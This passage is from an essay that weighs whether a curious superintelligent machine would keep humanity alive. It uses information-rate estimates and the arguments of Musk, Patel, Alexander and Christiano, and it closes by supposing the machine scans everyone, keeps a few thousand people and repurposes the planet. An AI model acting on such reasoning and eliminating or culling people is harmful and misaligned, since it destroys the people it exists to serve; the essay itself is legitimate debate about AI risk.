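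A living civilisation offers more to study than any specimen or record, because it keeps producing new things. Musk told Patel that a machine that eliminated humanity would lose the chance to see how humanity might evolve. A perfect record of Bonn in 1780, when Beethoven was nine, would not include the Ninth Symphony. A simulation started from that record might produce another great composer, but small differences would build up, and the machine would never learn what the real people would have done.

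Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys about 10 bits per second. As a very rough estimate, eight billion people awake for sixteen hours a day therefore produce about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ bits of new information a year. By Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁵ bits per mind, they already have 8 × 10²⁴ bits in their heads. A machine would have to watch them for almost five million years to collect as much as it could get by scanning everyone once.

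Raw bits are a poor measure of understanding, and most of what is in people's heads may be of no use to the machine. Still, a mind that wanted information about people would probably begin by scanning them. It might also want more people to be born and grow up, because each of the about 130 million babies born each year would give it a new mind to scan. But it would have much less reason to keep people alive after it had scanned them.

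Musk's claim also depends on how interesting humans are compared with everything else a machine could make. Patel objected that people are not as interesting as what the machine could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and that many copies of the same robot are not very interesting. This is a good answer if the robots are identical, but Patel pointed out that the machine could make a million different kinds. Alexander asked whether humans are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people. He thought that after a thousand years of studying humans, a machine would surely find the lizard-people more appealing.

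A defender of Musk can reply that the machine could put the lizard-people on Mars. It would lose little by leaving the Earth its sunlight, and humanity is the only technological species known to have evolved by itself. A curious machine that destroyed humanity would lose something very rare and gain very little. Curiosity might therefore give the machine the slight preference for humanity that Christiano thought could be enough to save it.

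But humans are rare as a species, and the machine could preserve the species without preserving everyone. Musk's point about identical robots also applies to people. If one more robot of the same model teaches the machine almost nothing, so does one more human who is much like the other eight billion. A machine that agreed with Musk might keep a few thousand people, chosen for their different languages and temperaments, and use the rest of the planet for something it had not seen before.
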